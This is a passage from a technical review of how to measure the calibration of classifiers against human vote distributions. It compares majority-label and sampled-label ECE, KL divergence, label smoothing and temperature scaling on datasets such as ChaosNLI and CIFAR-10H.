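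The measure doesn't depend on which classes the model favours. Probabilities of 0.13, 0.62 and 0.25 have the same entropy as votes of 62/25/13, even though they rank the wrong class first. It also doesn't depend on the level of uncertainty, because halving the model's entropy on every item leaves the correlation unchanged. Baan and colleagues compare the levels directly by subtracting the entropy of the votes from the model's. For the overconfident model in the earlier example, this gives 0.39 − 0.91 = −0.52 nats. They also report how often the model ranks the classes in the same order as the votes, which tests for errors that entropy doesn't detect.

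*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows how far results on KL divergence and entropy correlation can differ. Kohli took a language model already trained on natural language inference and trained versions of it on 2,179 ChaosNLI items. One version used majority labels, another used the vote shares, and others used label smoothing, which replaces a fraction α of each majority label with a uniform distribution and so adds the same uncertainty to every item. The table gives averages over five runs on 467 test items.

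| Training target | Brier score against vote shares | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.118 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.098 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Vote shares | 0.079 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Label smoothing with α = 0.2 improved KL divergence by more than half as much as 100 votes per item did, without extra annotation, but it did not improve entropy correlation. Heavier smoothing (α = 0.5) gave a lower KL divergence than vote shares on the most disputed third of the items (0.143 against 0.167). On the clearest third, its KL divergence was more than twice as high (0.265 against 0.121), because the model had learned to spread out its probabilities on every item.

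The model trained on vote shares minimises KL divergence during training, so comparing models by KL divergence might give it an unfair advantage. Kohli therefore repeated the comparison with 80 of the 100 votes for training and the other 20 for testing, and reached the same conclusions. No model was trained to optimise the Brier score or entropy correlation.

### Training on vote shares across three datasets

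Singh and colleagues tested whether the benefit of soft labels extends beyond one task. Their paper first appeared in November 2025 as *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, and they revised and retitled it in 2026. They compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets:

- the 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI
- POPQUORN, which has 3,700 texts that people rated for politeness in five classes, with 6.7 votes each on average
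- CIFAR-10H-Hard, a set of 1,103 CIFAR-10H images that the team picked to cover every level of disagreement

For each dataset, they fed the output of a fixed, pretrained model into a small two-layer network and trained only that network. Both versions used the same data and design, though the team chose settings such as the learning rate separately for each. The table gives averages over ten runs.

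| Dataset | Accuracy: majority → soft | KL: majority → soft | Cut in KL | Rise in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 | 13% | 119% |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 | 16% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 | 32% | 40% |

Soft labels lowered KL divergence on all three datasets without a significant loss of accuracy. The average reduction was about 20%. Singh and colleagues report it as 32%, which is the figure for CIFAR-10H-Hard alone. On ChaosNLI, entropy correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28, a large percentage increase from a very low base.

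The choice of model can matter more than the choice of labels. On ChaosNLI, Kohli's model had a KL divergence of 0.226 after training on majority labels, below the 0.319 that Singh and colleagues reached with soft labels. The test items differed, but the gap is large. For comparison, assigning equal probabilities to all three classes would give a divergence of about 0.45. Kohli trained the whole language model, which could already do the task, whereas Singh and colleagues' small networks had to learn it from ChaosNLI.

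Singh and colleagues did not include label smoothing, so their KL results do not show whether the networks learned about particular items or only became less confident overall. The higher entropy correlations are better evidence that the networks learned which items people disagree about.

Pavlovic and colleagues point out that new votes can also help a model by correcting the majority label. To separate this benefit from that of soft labels, they collected about six new judgements per image for two sets of handwritten digits, the standard MNIST dataset and a set of artificial digits, each a blend of two, that a model had labelled. The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the artificial ones.

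They then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. On the artificial images that people disagreed about, the KL divergence of one network, LeNet, was 1.61 with the original labels, 0.91 with the new majority labels and 0.48 with the soft labels. More than half of the improvement came from changing which single label counted as correct. On the disputed MNIST images, the figures were 2.21, 1.66 and 0.67, and most of the improvement came from switching from majority labels to soft labels.

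The same issue affects the CIFAR-10H results. Peterson and colleagues compared human votes with CIFAR-10's original labels, so some of their improvements could come from corrected labels. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving their majority labels from the same votes as their soft labels.

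## Why a model that matches human votes can have a high calibration error

Training on vote shares brings a model's probabilities closer to the human votes, often without lowering accuracy. It can also make the model's calibration look worse. The usual measure is majority-label ECE, which treats the majority label as the correct answer. Even a model that reproduces every vote share exactly can score badly on it. Baan and colleagues use such a model to argue against measuring calibration on items where annotators disagree.

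### A perfect copy of the votes

They imagine a classifier, which they call the oracle, that looks up the votes on each test item and outputs the vote shares as its probabilities. Their argument has six steps:

1. People label an item by drawing independently from one distribution, which the vote shares estimate.
2. A classifier that outputs this distribution for every item should count as perfectly calibrated.
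3. Researchers score a classifier's top class against the majority label.
4. The oracle's top class is the class with the most votes, so it always matches the majority label, and its accuracy is 1.
5. The oracle's confidence is the majority's share of the votes, which is below 1 whenever anyone disagreed.
6. Accuracy is therefore higher than confidence, and ECE is above zero.

Step 6 contradicts step 2. Baan and colleagues resolve this by rejecting step 3 and conclude that agreement with the majority is a poor standard of correctness for calibration. The oracle could lower its ECE only by reporting more certainty than people have.

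Step 4 needs a rule for ties. In one item from Nie and colleagues, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise. Fifty people thought this meant the person was falling to safety, and 50 chose "neutral". The oracle and the test set must break ties the same way, or the oracle will get some of these items wrong. The argument also depends on step 2, which is a judgement about what a model's probabilities should mean.

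### The size of the oracle's error

Let s_i be the majority's share of the votes on item i. Every bin has an accuracy of 1 and a mean confidence equal to the average of s_i over its items, so

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × (1 − average of s_i in B_m) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i s_i

The oracle's majority-label ECE is 1 minus the mean majority share. The bin sizes cancel, so the result is the same for equal-width bins, equal-mass bins or a single bin. Debiasing doesn't change the score either, because the correction for noise is zero in a bin with an accuracy of 1. Adding test items only makes the estimate of the mean majority share more precise.

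The score therefore measures how much people disagree about the items. It is zero if everyone agrees on every item, and it reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/K if the votes on every item are split evenly among all K classes.

Calibration error computed separately for each class has the same problem. On an item with majority share s, the oracle's probability for the majority label is too low by 1 − s, and its probabilities for the other classes are too high by 1 − s in total. Averaged over K classes, the error is at most 2(1 − s̄)/K, where s̄ is the mean majority share. It can be smaller because some of these errors cancel within bins.

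### The oracle on ChaosNLI

Baan and colleagues calculated the oracle's scores on the 1,514 SNLI items in ChaosNLI and compared them with those of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on SNLI's single labels.

| Measure | RoBERTa | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Majority-label ECE | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| ECE averaged over classes | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Mean total variation distance from the votes | 0.26 | 0 |
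| Share of items with the classes in the same order as the votes | 0.62 | 1.00 |

RoBERTa gets a quarter of the items wrong and its predictions are far from the human votes, yet it has a lower ECE than the oracle. By the formula, the oracle's ECE of 0.25 means the majority share averages 75% on these items. The class-by-class score should then be at most 2 × 0.25/3, or about 0.17, and the reported score is just below that, at 0.16.

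The gap is this large partly because Nie and colleagues chose items with weak agreement. In their pilot on pairs whose five original labels all matched, the average entropy was roughly that of a 94/6 split. If every pair were split 94/6, the oracle's ECE would be only about 0.06.

### Training on votes or on majority labels

Nobody could deploy the oracle, because it needs the votes on the items it is classifying. Kohli found the same conflict in two of the versions compared in the previous section, which had to predict the votes on new items. One was trained on ChaosNLI's majority labels and the other on its vote shares.

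Both models started from DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million parameters, and trained for five passes through the data with the same settings. For each, Kohli kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on the kind of label it was trained on. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Measure on the test items | Trained on majority labels | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|
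| Accuracy | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Majority-label ECE | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| KL divergence from the votes | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| KL, third of items with the least disagreement | 0.158 | 0.121 |
| KL, middle third | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| KL, third of items with the most disagreement | 0.299 | 0.167 |

Training on vote shares cut KL divergence by 40% but nearly tripled ECE. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in ECE is much larger than the variation between runs (standard deviation about 0.01 for both versions). The majority-label version's ECE was 0.036, and a perfectly calibrated model could easily score that high on 467 items from noise alone.

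Kohli attributes the higher ECE to underconfidence relative to the majority labels, and the figures fit this. If the version trained on vote shares were underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence would be its accuracy minus its ECE, or 0.778 − 0.098 = 0.68. That is close to the average agreement among ChaosNLI's annotators, which Tao and colleagues put at about 67%.

The version trained on vote shares is better calibrated against the votes than the other version. Kohli split the Brier score against vote shares into a calibration part and a part that reflects how well the predictions separate items with different votes. The calibration part was 0.005 for the version trained on vote shares and 0.033 for the other.

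#### The objection about the training loss

The version trained on vote shares also used KL divergence as its training loss, so Kohli repeated the comparison with 80 votes per item for training and the other 20 for testing. In this repeat, KL divergence was 0.171 after training on vote shares and 0.212 for the better of two versions trained with label smoothing. Entropy correlation was 0.577 after training on vote shares and 0.425 after training on majority labels.

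Chance variation in the votes is enough to explain the whole rise in KL divergence from 0.136 to 0.171, so the rise does not mean that the model had overfitted. With three classes, chance variation in n votes adds roughly 1/n to the average KL divergence, which is 0.05 for 20 votes and 0.01 for 100. The difference of 0.04 is larger than the rise of 0.035.

In this check, Kohli couldn't separate the votes by annotator because ChaosNLI provides only the total votes for each item. The results might differ for another group of annotators.

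The objection also applies to majority-label ECE, which uses the same kind of label that the other version trained on. Each version therefore did better on the measure that matched its training.

KL divergence also improved on two other splits of the data. It fell from 0.356 to 0.145 with the larger model RoBERTa-large, and from 0.387 to 0.208 with a DeBERTa model that had no earlier training on the task. The evidence that ECE rises as KL divergence falls comes from one model and one split.

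### When the correct answer is a randomly drawn vote

Sampled-label ECE is an alternative to majority-label ECE. It draws one vote at random from each item's human label distribution and counts that vote as the correct answer. Tao and colleagues repeat the draw 100 times and average the results. The oracle provably has no calibration error on this measure.

Let h_k(x) be the probability that a random annotator gives item x the label k. Let k*(x) be the most likely label and c(x) its probability. The oracle answers k*(x) with confidence c(x). For a randomly drawn vote Y,

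P(Y = k*(x) | x) = h_{k*(x)}(x) = c(x)

So on each item, the chance that the oracle is correct equals its confidence. Now take all the items on which its confidence is p:

P(correct | confidence = p) = E[c(x) | c(x) = p] = p

This is the definition of calibration. Within any bin, the expected accuracy and the mean confidence both equal the average of c(x), so the population ECE is zero for any choice of bins.

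On a real test set, chance still produces some error. With 1,514 items and 15 equally filled bins, the oracle's sampled-label ECE would be about 0.03, compared with its majority-label ECE of 0.25. Only the sampled-label ECE would shrink with more items. Averaging over many draws does not remove the noise, because the noise adds a positive amount to each draw's ECE.

The proof also assumes that the oracle has the true human label distribution, and five votes are too few to determine it. Suppose the population splits 60/40 and the oracle copies the shares from five votes. Its confidence averages 0.70, but a new vote matches its answer only 54% of the time. With 100 votes the gap is much smaller. Even if the population is evenly split, the larger share averages only about 0.54, compared with a true share of 0.50.

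The two calculations use the same oracle predictions, bins and ECE formula and differ only in which label counts as correct, so the conflict comes from the majority label. The oracle only shows that majority-label ECE is unsuitable for testing whether a model matches the votes, but Baan and colleagues conclude more broadly that ECE is not applicable to data on which people inherently disagree. Tao and colleagues take the narrower view, keeping ECE and replacing the label.

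With the same bins, majority-label ECE and the population value of sampled-label ECE differ by at most 1 minus the mean majority share. To see why, take an item whose majority label has vote share s. Measured against the majority label, the model's accuracy on that item is 1 or 0. Measured against a randomly drawn vote, its expected accuracy is the vote share of the label it chose. If it chose the majority label, the two accuracies differ by 1 − s. If it chose another label, they differ by that label's share, which is at most 1 − s. The oracle, which predicts the human vote shares exactly, reaches the limit, which is 0.25 on the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. If every item is unanimous, the two scores are identical.

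### Three models on the same items

Suppose a two-class test set is so large that chance variation is negligible. People agree completely on half the items and split 60/40 on the other half. Three models all choose the majority label every time, but with different confidence:

- Model A copies the votes, so its confidence is 1.00 on the unanimous items and 0.60 on the split ones.
- Model B always has a confidence of 0.99.
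- Model C always has a confidence of 0.80.

| Model | Majority-label ECE | Sampled-label ECE | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, copies the votes | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B, always 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| C, always 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |

All three models have an accuracy of 1 against the majority label, so each model's ECE is 1 minus its mean confidence. Model A's mean confidence is (1.00 + 0.60)/2 = 0.80, the same as Model C's.

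The models are right on all the unanimous items and 60% of the split ones when the label is a vote drawn from each item's human votes. Model A's confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. Models B and C each give every item the same confidence, and their overall accuracy is 80%, so Model B is overconfident by 0.19 and Model C is calibrated.

Most of Model B's KL divergence comes from the split items, where it gives a probability of only 0.01 to the label that 40% of people chose:

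0.60 × log(0.60/0.99) + 0.40 × log(0.40/0.01) = 1.18

On the unanimous items, the divergence is log(1/0.99), or 0.01, which brings the average to 0.59. Model C's divergence is 0.10 on the split items and 0.22 on the unanimous ones.

Majority-label ECE ranks Model B first and does not distinguish A from C. KL divergence ranks A first, C second and B last. Someone who chose Model B for its low majority-label ECE would get a confidence of 0.99 on items where two in five people disagree with its answer. Sampled-label ECE correctly gives B a worse score than A and C, but it does not distinguish A from C, even though only A's predictions reflect which items people dispute.

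### The number of votes behind the majority label

Majority-label ECE also depends on the number of votes per item, because a small panel's majority label varies by chance. The next table compares Models A and B again, using majority labels from panels of different sizes.

| Votes per item | Chance that the 60% label wins | ECE of Model A | ECE of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 0.19 |
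| 5 | 68% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.20 | 0.01 |

With one vote per item, majority-label ECE is the same as sampled-label ECE, and Model A has no calibration error. Adding votes raises Model A's majority-label ECE, and from 17 votes per item, Model B has the lower ECE. Better annotation therefore makes the model that matches people look less calibrated, although neither model has changed. Majority-label ECE may also measure different things in two papers if one used three annotators per item and the other used 100.

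Training on majority labels has a similar effect on a model's confidence. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a two-class task in which m people label each item independently. The model is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of an item's features into a probability. A model trained on every individual label learns the probability that one person will choose each class, while a model trained on majority labels learns roughly the probability that a majority of m people will choose it. The second model's log-odds are therefore too large for predicting one person's label, by a factor proportional to √m. In the paper's experiments on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, training on majority labels also produced poorly calibrated models.

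Majority labels are not always worse for training. Cheng and colleagues show that when a model's assumptions about the annotators are wrong, adding annotators can stop helping if the model is trained on every label. A model trained on majority labels still gets better at choosing the class as annotators are added, but its probabilities do not improve.

### Sampled and thresholded outcomes

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, extends the criticism of ECE to every label that is itself a probability, such as a vote share or a doctor's stated confidence. The paper proposes a form of soft-label ECE instead. Its argument, however, treats two ways of turning a probability into a yes-or-no outcome as if they were the same. For an item with a "yes" probability of 0.6:

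- Sampling gives "yes" 60% of the time, like drawing one vote.
- Thresholding at one half always gives "yes", like taking the majority label.

Leznik first acknowledges that, with sampled outcomes, the ECE of a model that outputs the true probabilities tends to zero as the data grow. The paper later claims that such a model has a structural error that more data cannot remove. It writes this error as

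E | p*(X) − P(Y = 1 | p*(X)) |

where p*(X) is the true probability for item X and Y is the outcome. But if Y is sampled with probability p*(X), the second term equals p*(X), and the error is zero.

Leznik supports the claim with an item whose true probability is 0.51. A prediction of 0.51 differs from the outcome, which is 0 or 1, by 0.50 on average. A prediction of 0.99 differs from it by 0.49 on average, so ECE is supposedly lower for the overconfident prediction. But this calculation takes the absolute difference for each outcome separately, whereas ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before taking the difference. Over many such items, 51% of the outcomes are "yes", so the gap is 0 for the prediction of 0.51 and 0.48 for the prediction of 0.99.

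The paper's simulations use only thresholded outcomes. In the main one, the model that outputs the true probabilities has an ECE of about 0.115 at every sample size from 500 to 10,000. This matches the oracle result, since the more likely outcome has an average probability of 0.885 and 1 − 0.885 is 0.115. Leznik also tests overconfident and underconfident models, whose log-odds are 3 times and 0.4 times the true values.

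| Model | ECE with thresholded outcomes | ECE with unlimited sampled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.115 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.039 | 0.077 |
| Underconfident | 0.253 | 0.138 |

The last column contains the scores that Leznik reports for soft-label ECE. Ordinary ECE with sampled outcomes approaches the same scores as the sample grows, because the share of "yes" outcomes in each bin approaches the average true probability. Sampling the outcomes is therefore enough to put the correct model first without changing the ECE formula. Leznik writes that "more data makes ECE more confidently wrong", but this is true only when the outcomes are thresholded.

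### What the probability is supposed to predict

Majority-label ECE is a reasonable measure if a model's confidence is meant to be the probability that its answer matches the majority. Step 2 of the oracle argument instead assumes that the probabilities should match the spread of human answers. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes these two purposes. A system that declines to answer questions it is likely to get wrong needs the probability that its answer is right, while someone studying the range of views in a population needs to know how often people give each answer.

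After 100 votes on the 62/25/13 item, "entailment" is almost certainly the most common answer in the population, but the chance that the next person will choose it is about 62%. A single confidence score cannot match both probabilities. The oracle's confidence is the 62%, but majority-label ECE tests it as if it were the probability that "entailment" is the most common answer.

A model that has not seen the votes is also uncertain about how people voted. It might give "entailment" a probability of 0.62 because it expects people to disagree, or because it expects them to agree but isn't sure on which label. These situations call for different responses, but someone who sees only the probability can't tell which one applies.

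Papers that report ECE should therefore state which label they counted as correct. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven language models that labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. It compares each model's stated confidence with how often its label matches four references: its own label on a repeated run, its own label after a change in the task design, one person's label, and the human majority label. Confidence followed agreement between repeated runs more closely than agreement with people. A model in that study could therefore be poorly calibrated against human labels even if its confidence accurately predicted whether it would repeat its answer.

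## Why a low calibration error does not show that a model matches human votes

A model that reproduces the votes on every item has a sampled-label ECE of zero, but a model can score zero without reproducing them. Model C in the three-model example scored zero although it gave unanimous and disputed items the same confidence.

ECE can miss a mismatch like this because it averages over groups of items. It also considers only the model's top class, so it can miss mismatches in the other classes.

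### Groups and single items

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, and the chance of being right can differ from item to item within the group. To match human votes, the model's probability for every label on each item must equal the share of people who would choose that label.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to each person in a group. Everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, while only 20% of the other half do. The model would then be wrong by 40 percentage points for each half but right on average. Narrower bins would not expose these errors, because everyone in the group has exactly the same predicted risk.

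Many different models can be calibrated on the same data. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) prove in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* that sorting items into groups in any way, then giving each item its group's average label distribution, produces a calibrated model. If every item has its own group, the result is the oracle. If all items share one group, the model is still perfectly calibrated, but it outputs the same average vote shares for every item and so gives no information about which items divide people.

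KL divergence detects the difference. Let h be the vote distribution on an item and p the model's output. Let c be the average vote distribution over all the items that receive that same output. Then, averaging over items,

mean KL(h‖p) = mean KL(c‖p) + mean KL(h‖c)

The term with c and p is the calibration loss, which is zero if the model is fully calibrated against the votes. The term with h and c is the grouping loss, which measures how much the votes vary among items to which the model gives the same confidence. Model C has a calibration loss of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.16. Model B, which always has a confidence of 0.99, has the same grouping loss and a calibration loss of 0.43, which add up to the 0.59 in the earlier table.

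Temperature scaling can reduce only the calibration loss, because it keeps identical outputs identical and different outputs different. The groups of items with the same output, and the votes in each group, therefore stay the same. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes a similar point about recalibration in general, using a model that always predicts 0.5 when the true probabilities are 0.9 or 0.1. Recalibration doesn't help this model because it is already calibrated, so there is no calibration error for it to correct.

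Researchers cannot measure grouping loss directly when each item has only one label. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by dividing items with the same confidence into regions of similar items. If a model's confidence is 0.7 in two regions, but outcomes average 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other, the model has grouping loss. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, especially on data that differed from the training data. Researchers don't need this estimate when a dataset has many votes per item, because they can compare each prediction with that item's votes.

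### What top-class ECE ignores

Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe two classifiers given the same image. Both assign "no creature" a probability of 0.9, but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal". ECE does not distinguish between these outputs, although a self-driving car might need to respond to them differently.

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, distinguish three definitions of calibration:

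- **Confidence calibration** covers only the top class: P(correct | confidence = p) = p.
- **Classwise calibration** covers each class separately: P(label is k | p_k = s) = s, for every class k and probability s.
- **Multiclass calibration** covers the whole output: among items with the output (s_1, …, s_K), a share s_k has the label k, for every class.

ECE is based on confidence calibration. The three definitions of calibration can differ even when there are only two classes, although Silva Filho and colleagues write that they are equivalent in that case. For example, the spam filter from the section on computing ECE had a top-class ECE of zero, yet 20% of the messages to which it gave a 0.1 probability of being spam were spam.

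Suppose people split 62/25/13 between entailment, neutral and contradiction on every item, and a model always outputs 0.62, 0.13 and 0.25. Its confidence is exactly right, so its sampled-label ECE is zero, apart from chance variation. It has swapped the other two classes, however, and predicts twice as many votes for contradiction as people give. The total variation distance is 0.12 on every item.Classwise ECE detects the swap. It computes a binned error for each class and averages the results:

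classwise ECE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / n) |acc(b, k) − conf(b, k)|

Here n_bk is the number of items whose probability for class k falls in bin b, and acc and conf have the same meaning as in adaptive calibration error. In the example, the error is 0 for entailment and 0.12 for each of the other classes, so classwise ECE is 0.08.

The probabilities that ECE ignores, those of every class but the top one, matter most when people disagree. Nixon and colleagues found that as they added noise to the labels, the second and third most likely classes were correct more often, and ECE became a worse approximation of the error across all classes. Improving calibration for the top class can also worsen it for the others. Kumar and colleagues cite results in which temperature scaling had better top-class calibration than vector scaling, which adjusts each class's score separately, but worse calibration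 class by class.

Classwise calibration can still hide errors. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a model with six equally common outputs:

| Class A: model → actual | Class B: model → actual | Class C: model → actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
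| 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

Every row is wrong by a total variation distance of 0.1. But the model gives class A a probability of 0.3 in two rows where the actual shares are 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. The errors for classes A and B cancel in this way at every predicted probability, and class C has no errors, so the model passes the classwise test. It also passes the confidence test, because its confidence in the top class is always 0.6 and its accuracy averages 0.6.

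Only multiclass calibration rules this out, and it is hard to estimate because it requires many items with nearly the same output. Rounding every probability to the nearest tenth sorts the outputs into 11 possible bins for two classes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. CIFAR-10H has ten classes but only 10,000 images, so most of these bins would be empty. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) describes the number of bins as growing exponentially with the number of classes.

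Even a perfect result would not establish a match to the votes. The model that always outputs the average vote shares is multiclass calibrated.

### Does calibrating a model make it match people?

*Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that a well-calibrated model has already captured human disagreement, so researchers can avoid the expense of collecting many votes per item. Its reasoning is that a calibrated model's confidence equals its accuracy, and accuracy comes from human judgements, so confidence must represent how those judgements are distributed.

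A low ECE does not show that a model matches the human votes on each item, because ECE measures accuracy over groups of items. That accuracy is the share of *items* on which the model agrees with one label, whereas the vote distribution is the share of *people* who choose each label for one item. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a similar mistake as common in the literature: treating a calibrated classifier's scores as the true probabilities for each input.

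*Distributed NLI* (2021) gives a better theoretical argument that a model can learn disagreement without many votes per item. It proves that if a randomly chosen annotator labels each training item, the expected training loss is lowest when the model outputs the full vote distribution. But this result applies only to the best possible model under that loss, and a model can be calibrated while still far from that optimum.

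Baan and colleagues tested the claim on ChaosNLI's SNLI items, which Wang and colleagues had also used. Both teams trained a language model on single labels, applied temperature scaling, and found the lowest ECE on the SNLI items at a temperature of 2.0.

| Model | Measure | Before | At T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Wang) | ECE | 0.134 | 0.024 |
| BERT (Wang) | Jensen–Shannon distance from the votes | 0.244 | 0.200 |
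| RoBERTa (Baan) | ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa (Baan) | Classwise ECE | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa (Baan) | Mean total variation distance from the votes | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa (Baan) | Share of items with the classes in the same order as the votes | 0.62 | 0.62 |

ECE fell by about 80% in both studies, while the distance from the votes fell by 18% in one and 15% in the other. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the two measures fell together, whereas Baan and colleagues emphasise how little the distance changed. Temperature scaling could not have changed the last row, because it never alters the order of the classes.

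Both teams chose this temperature using the test set, which they acknowledge one would not do in practice. Baan and colleagues did so to give temperature scaling its best chance of lowering ECE. When Wang and colleagues chose a temperature on separate data, they got 1.2, which reduced ECE only to 0.109 and the distance to 0.227.

#### Fewer bad errors and fewer exact matches

Baan and colleagues also looked at the errors item by item. Temperature scaling reduced the number of items on which RoBERTa's predictions were very far from the votes, but it also reduced the number on which they matched the votes almost exactly.

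Temperature scaling can bring a model's output closer to human votes on a disputed item and move it away by the same amount on a clear one. For example, a temperature of 2.0 turns an output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 into about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. If people split 62/25/13 on the item, the total variation distance between the output and the votes falls from 0.36 to 0.21. If everyone chose the top class, it rises from 0.02 to 0.17.

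Scaling also made the model too uncertain overall. Its entropy was on average 0.26 below that of the votes before scaling and 0.12 above it afterwards. The scaled model gave noticeable probability to its third choice, whereas a third choice rarely gets a noticeable share of human votes.

For comparison, Baan and colleagues drew two samples of 20 votes per item and treated each sample's vote shares as a classifier's output. The two samples had almost identical error distributions, with a KL divergence of 0.004 between them. The divergence from one sample's errors to RoBERTa's was 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after. The samples have a slight advantage because they come from the 100 votes used as the reference, but it is far too small to explain the gap.

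#### When the claim holds

Temperature scaling helped more on ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items, where BERT was badly overconfident. Wang and colleagues report that a temperature of 4.0, again chosen on the test set, reduced ECE from 0.297 to 0.030 and the Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.343 to 0.233. The original distance was worse than the 0.302 that Nie and colleagues found for equal probabilities. Scaling brought it below that, but it was still more than three times the 0.070 they found for their second group of people.

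On ordinary items, making the model less confident lowered its calibration error but made its predictions match the human votes less closely. Wang and colleagues tested temperature scaling on SNLI and MultiNLI items with five votes each, after removing those in ChaosNLI. On the SNLI items, ECE fell from 0.019 to 0.004, but the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predictions and the votes rose from 0.165 to 0.174. On the MultiNLI items, ECE fell from 0.055 to 0.014 and the distance rose from 0.190 to 0.220.

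They suspect that five votes are too few to give an accurate distribution. This may be part of the explanation, since five people often agree by chance on an item that would divide a larger group. But most of these items really are easy, and making the predictions less confident on easy items moves them further from the votes, even when the votes accurately reflect the larger group.

Wang and colleagues also compared label smoothing, which needs only one label per item, with training on the shares of five votes. On ChaosNLI's SNLI items, smoothing gave a lower ECE (0.029 against 0.051), but training on vote shares gave a smaller distance from the 100 human votes (0.192 against 0.233). Choosing by ECE would mean picking the model that matches people less well. On the MultiNLI items, smoothing was better on both measures, with a distance of 0.255 against 0.276. They set the strength of smoothing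 separately for each part of ChaosNLI and used much more of it on the MultiNLI part.

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) had already drawn a more cautious conclusion from similar results in *Capturing Label Distribution*. They chose a temperature that made the average entropy of a model's predictions match that of the votes. This reduced KL divergence from 0.548 to 0.281 on 500 SNLI items from ChaosNLI. But they write that such methods do not learn label distributions, because the softened model made no confident predictions, even on items where nearly everyone agreed.

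They then replaced 10,000 training items that had one label each with 1,000 items that had ten each, keeping the total number of labels the same. KL divergence fell to 0.203, and accuracy rose from 71% to 74%. The entropies of this model's predictions were also distributed much more like those of the human votes, with some items clear and others disputed.

### Label smoothing on clear and disputed items

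Kohli's experiment tests whether making every training target less certain can replace real votes. Label smoothing at α = 0.3 sets the target to 0.80 for the majority label and 0.10 for each of the others, whether or not people agreed. The table divides the test items into thirds by the entropy of their votes.

| Training target | ECE | KL, clearest third | KL, middle third | KL, most disputed third | Entropy correlation |
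|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.036 | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.446 |
| Vote shares | 0.098 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.643 |

Smoothing with α = 0.3 and training on vote shares gave practically the same majority-label ECE, 0.099 and 0.098. But the model trained on vote shares had a lower KL divergence overall (0.136 versus 0.177) and was much better at identifying which items people dispute.

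More smoothing improved the match with human votes on disputed items but worsened it on clear ones. No smoothing strength raised entropy correlation meaningfully above the majority-label model's.

When Kohli increased the smoothing parameter α from 0 to 0.2, KL divergence fell, but ECE more than doubled to 0.077. The model trained on majority labels was already well calibrated against those labels, so any softening made it underconfident relative to them. In the ChaosNLI tests by Wang and colleagues, the starting model was overconfident relative to both the majority labels and the human votes, so softening improved both ECE and KL divergence.

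Temperature scaling did not match the results of training on vote shares either. Kohli fitted a temperature of about 1.05 to the majority-label model, which left its entropy correlation almost unchanged at 0.491. After scaling, the best smoothed model had a KL divergence of 0.161 and an entropy correlation of 0.494, compared with 0.127 and 0.654 for the model trained on vote shares.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

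Besides the calibration part mentioned earlier, Kohli's split of the Brier score has a part that measures the ability to tell items apart. The split adapts a 1973 formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy to vote shares:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

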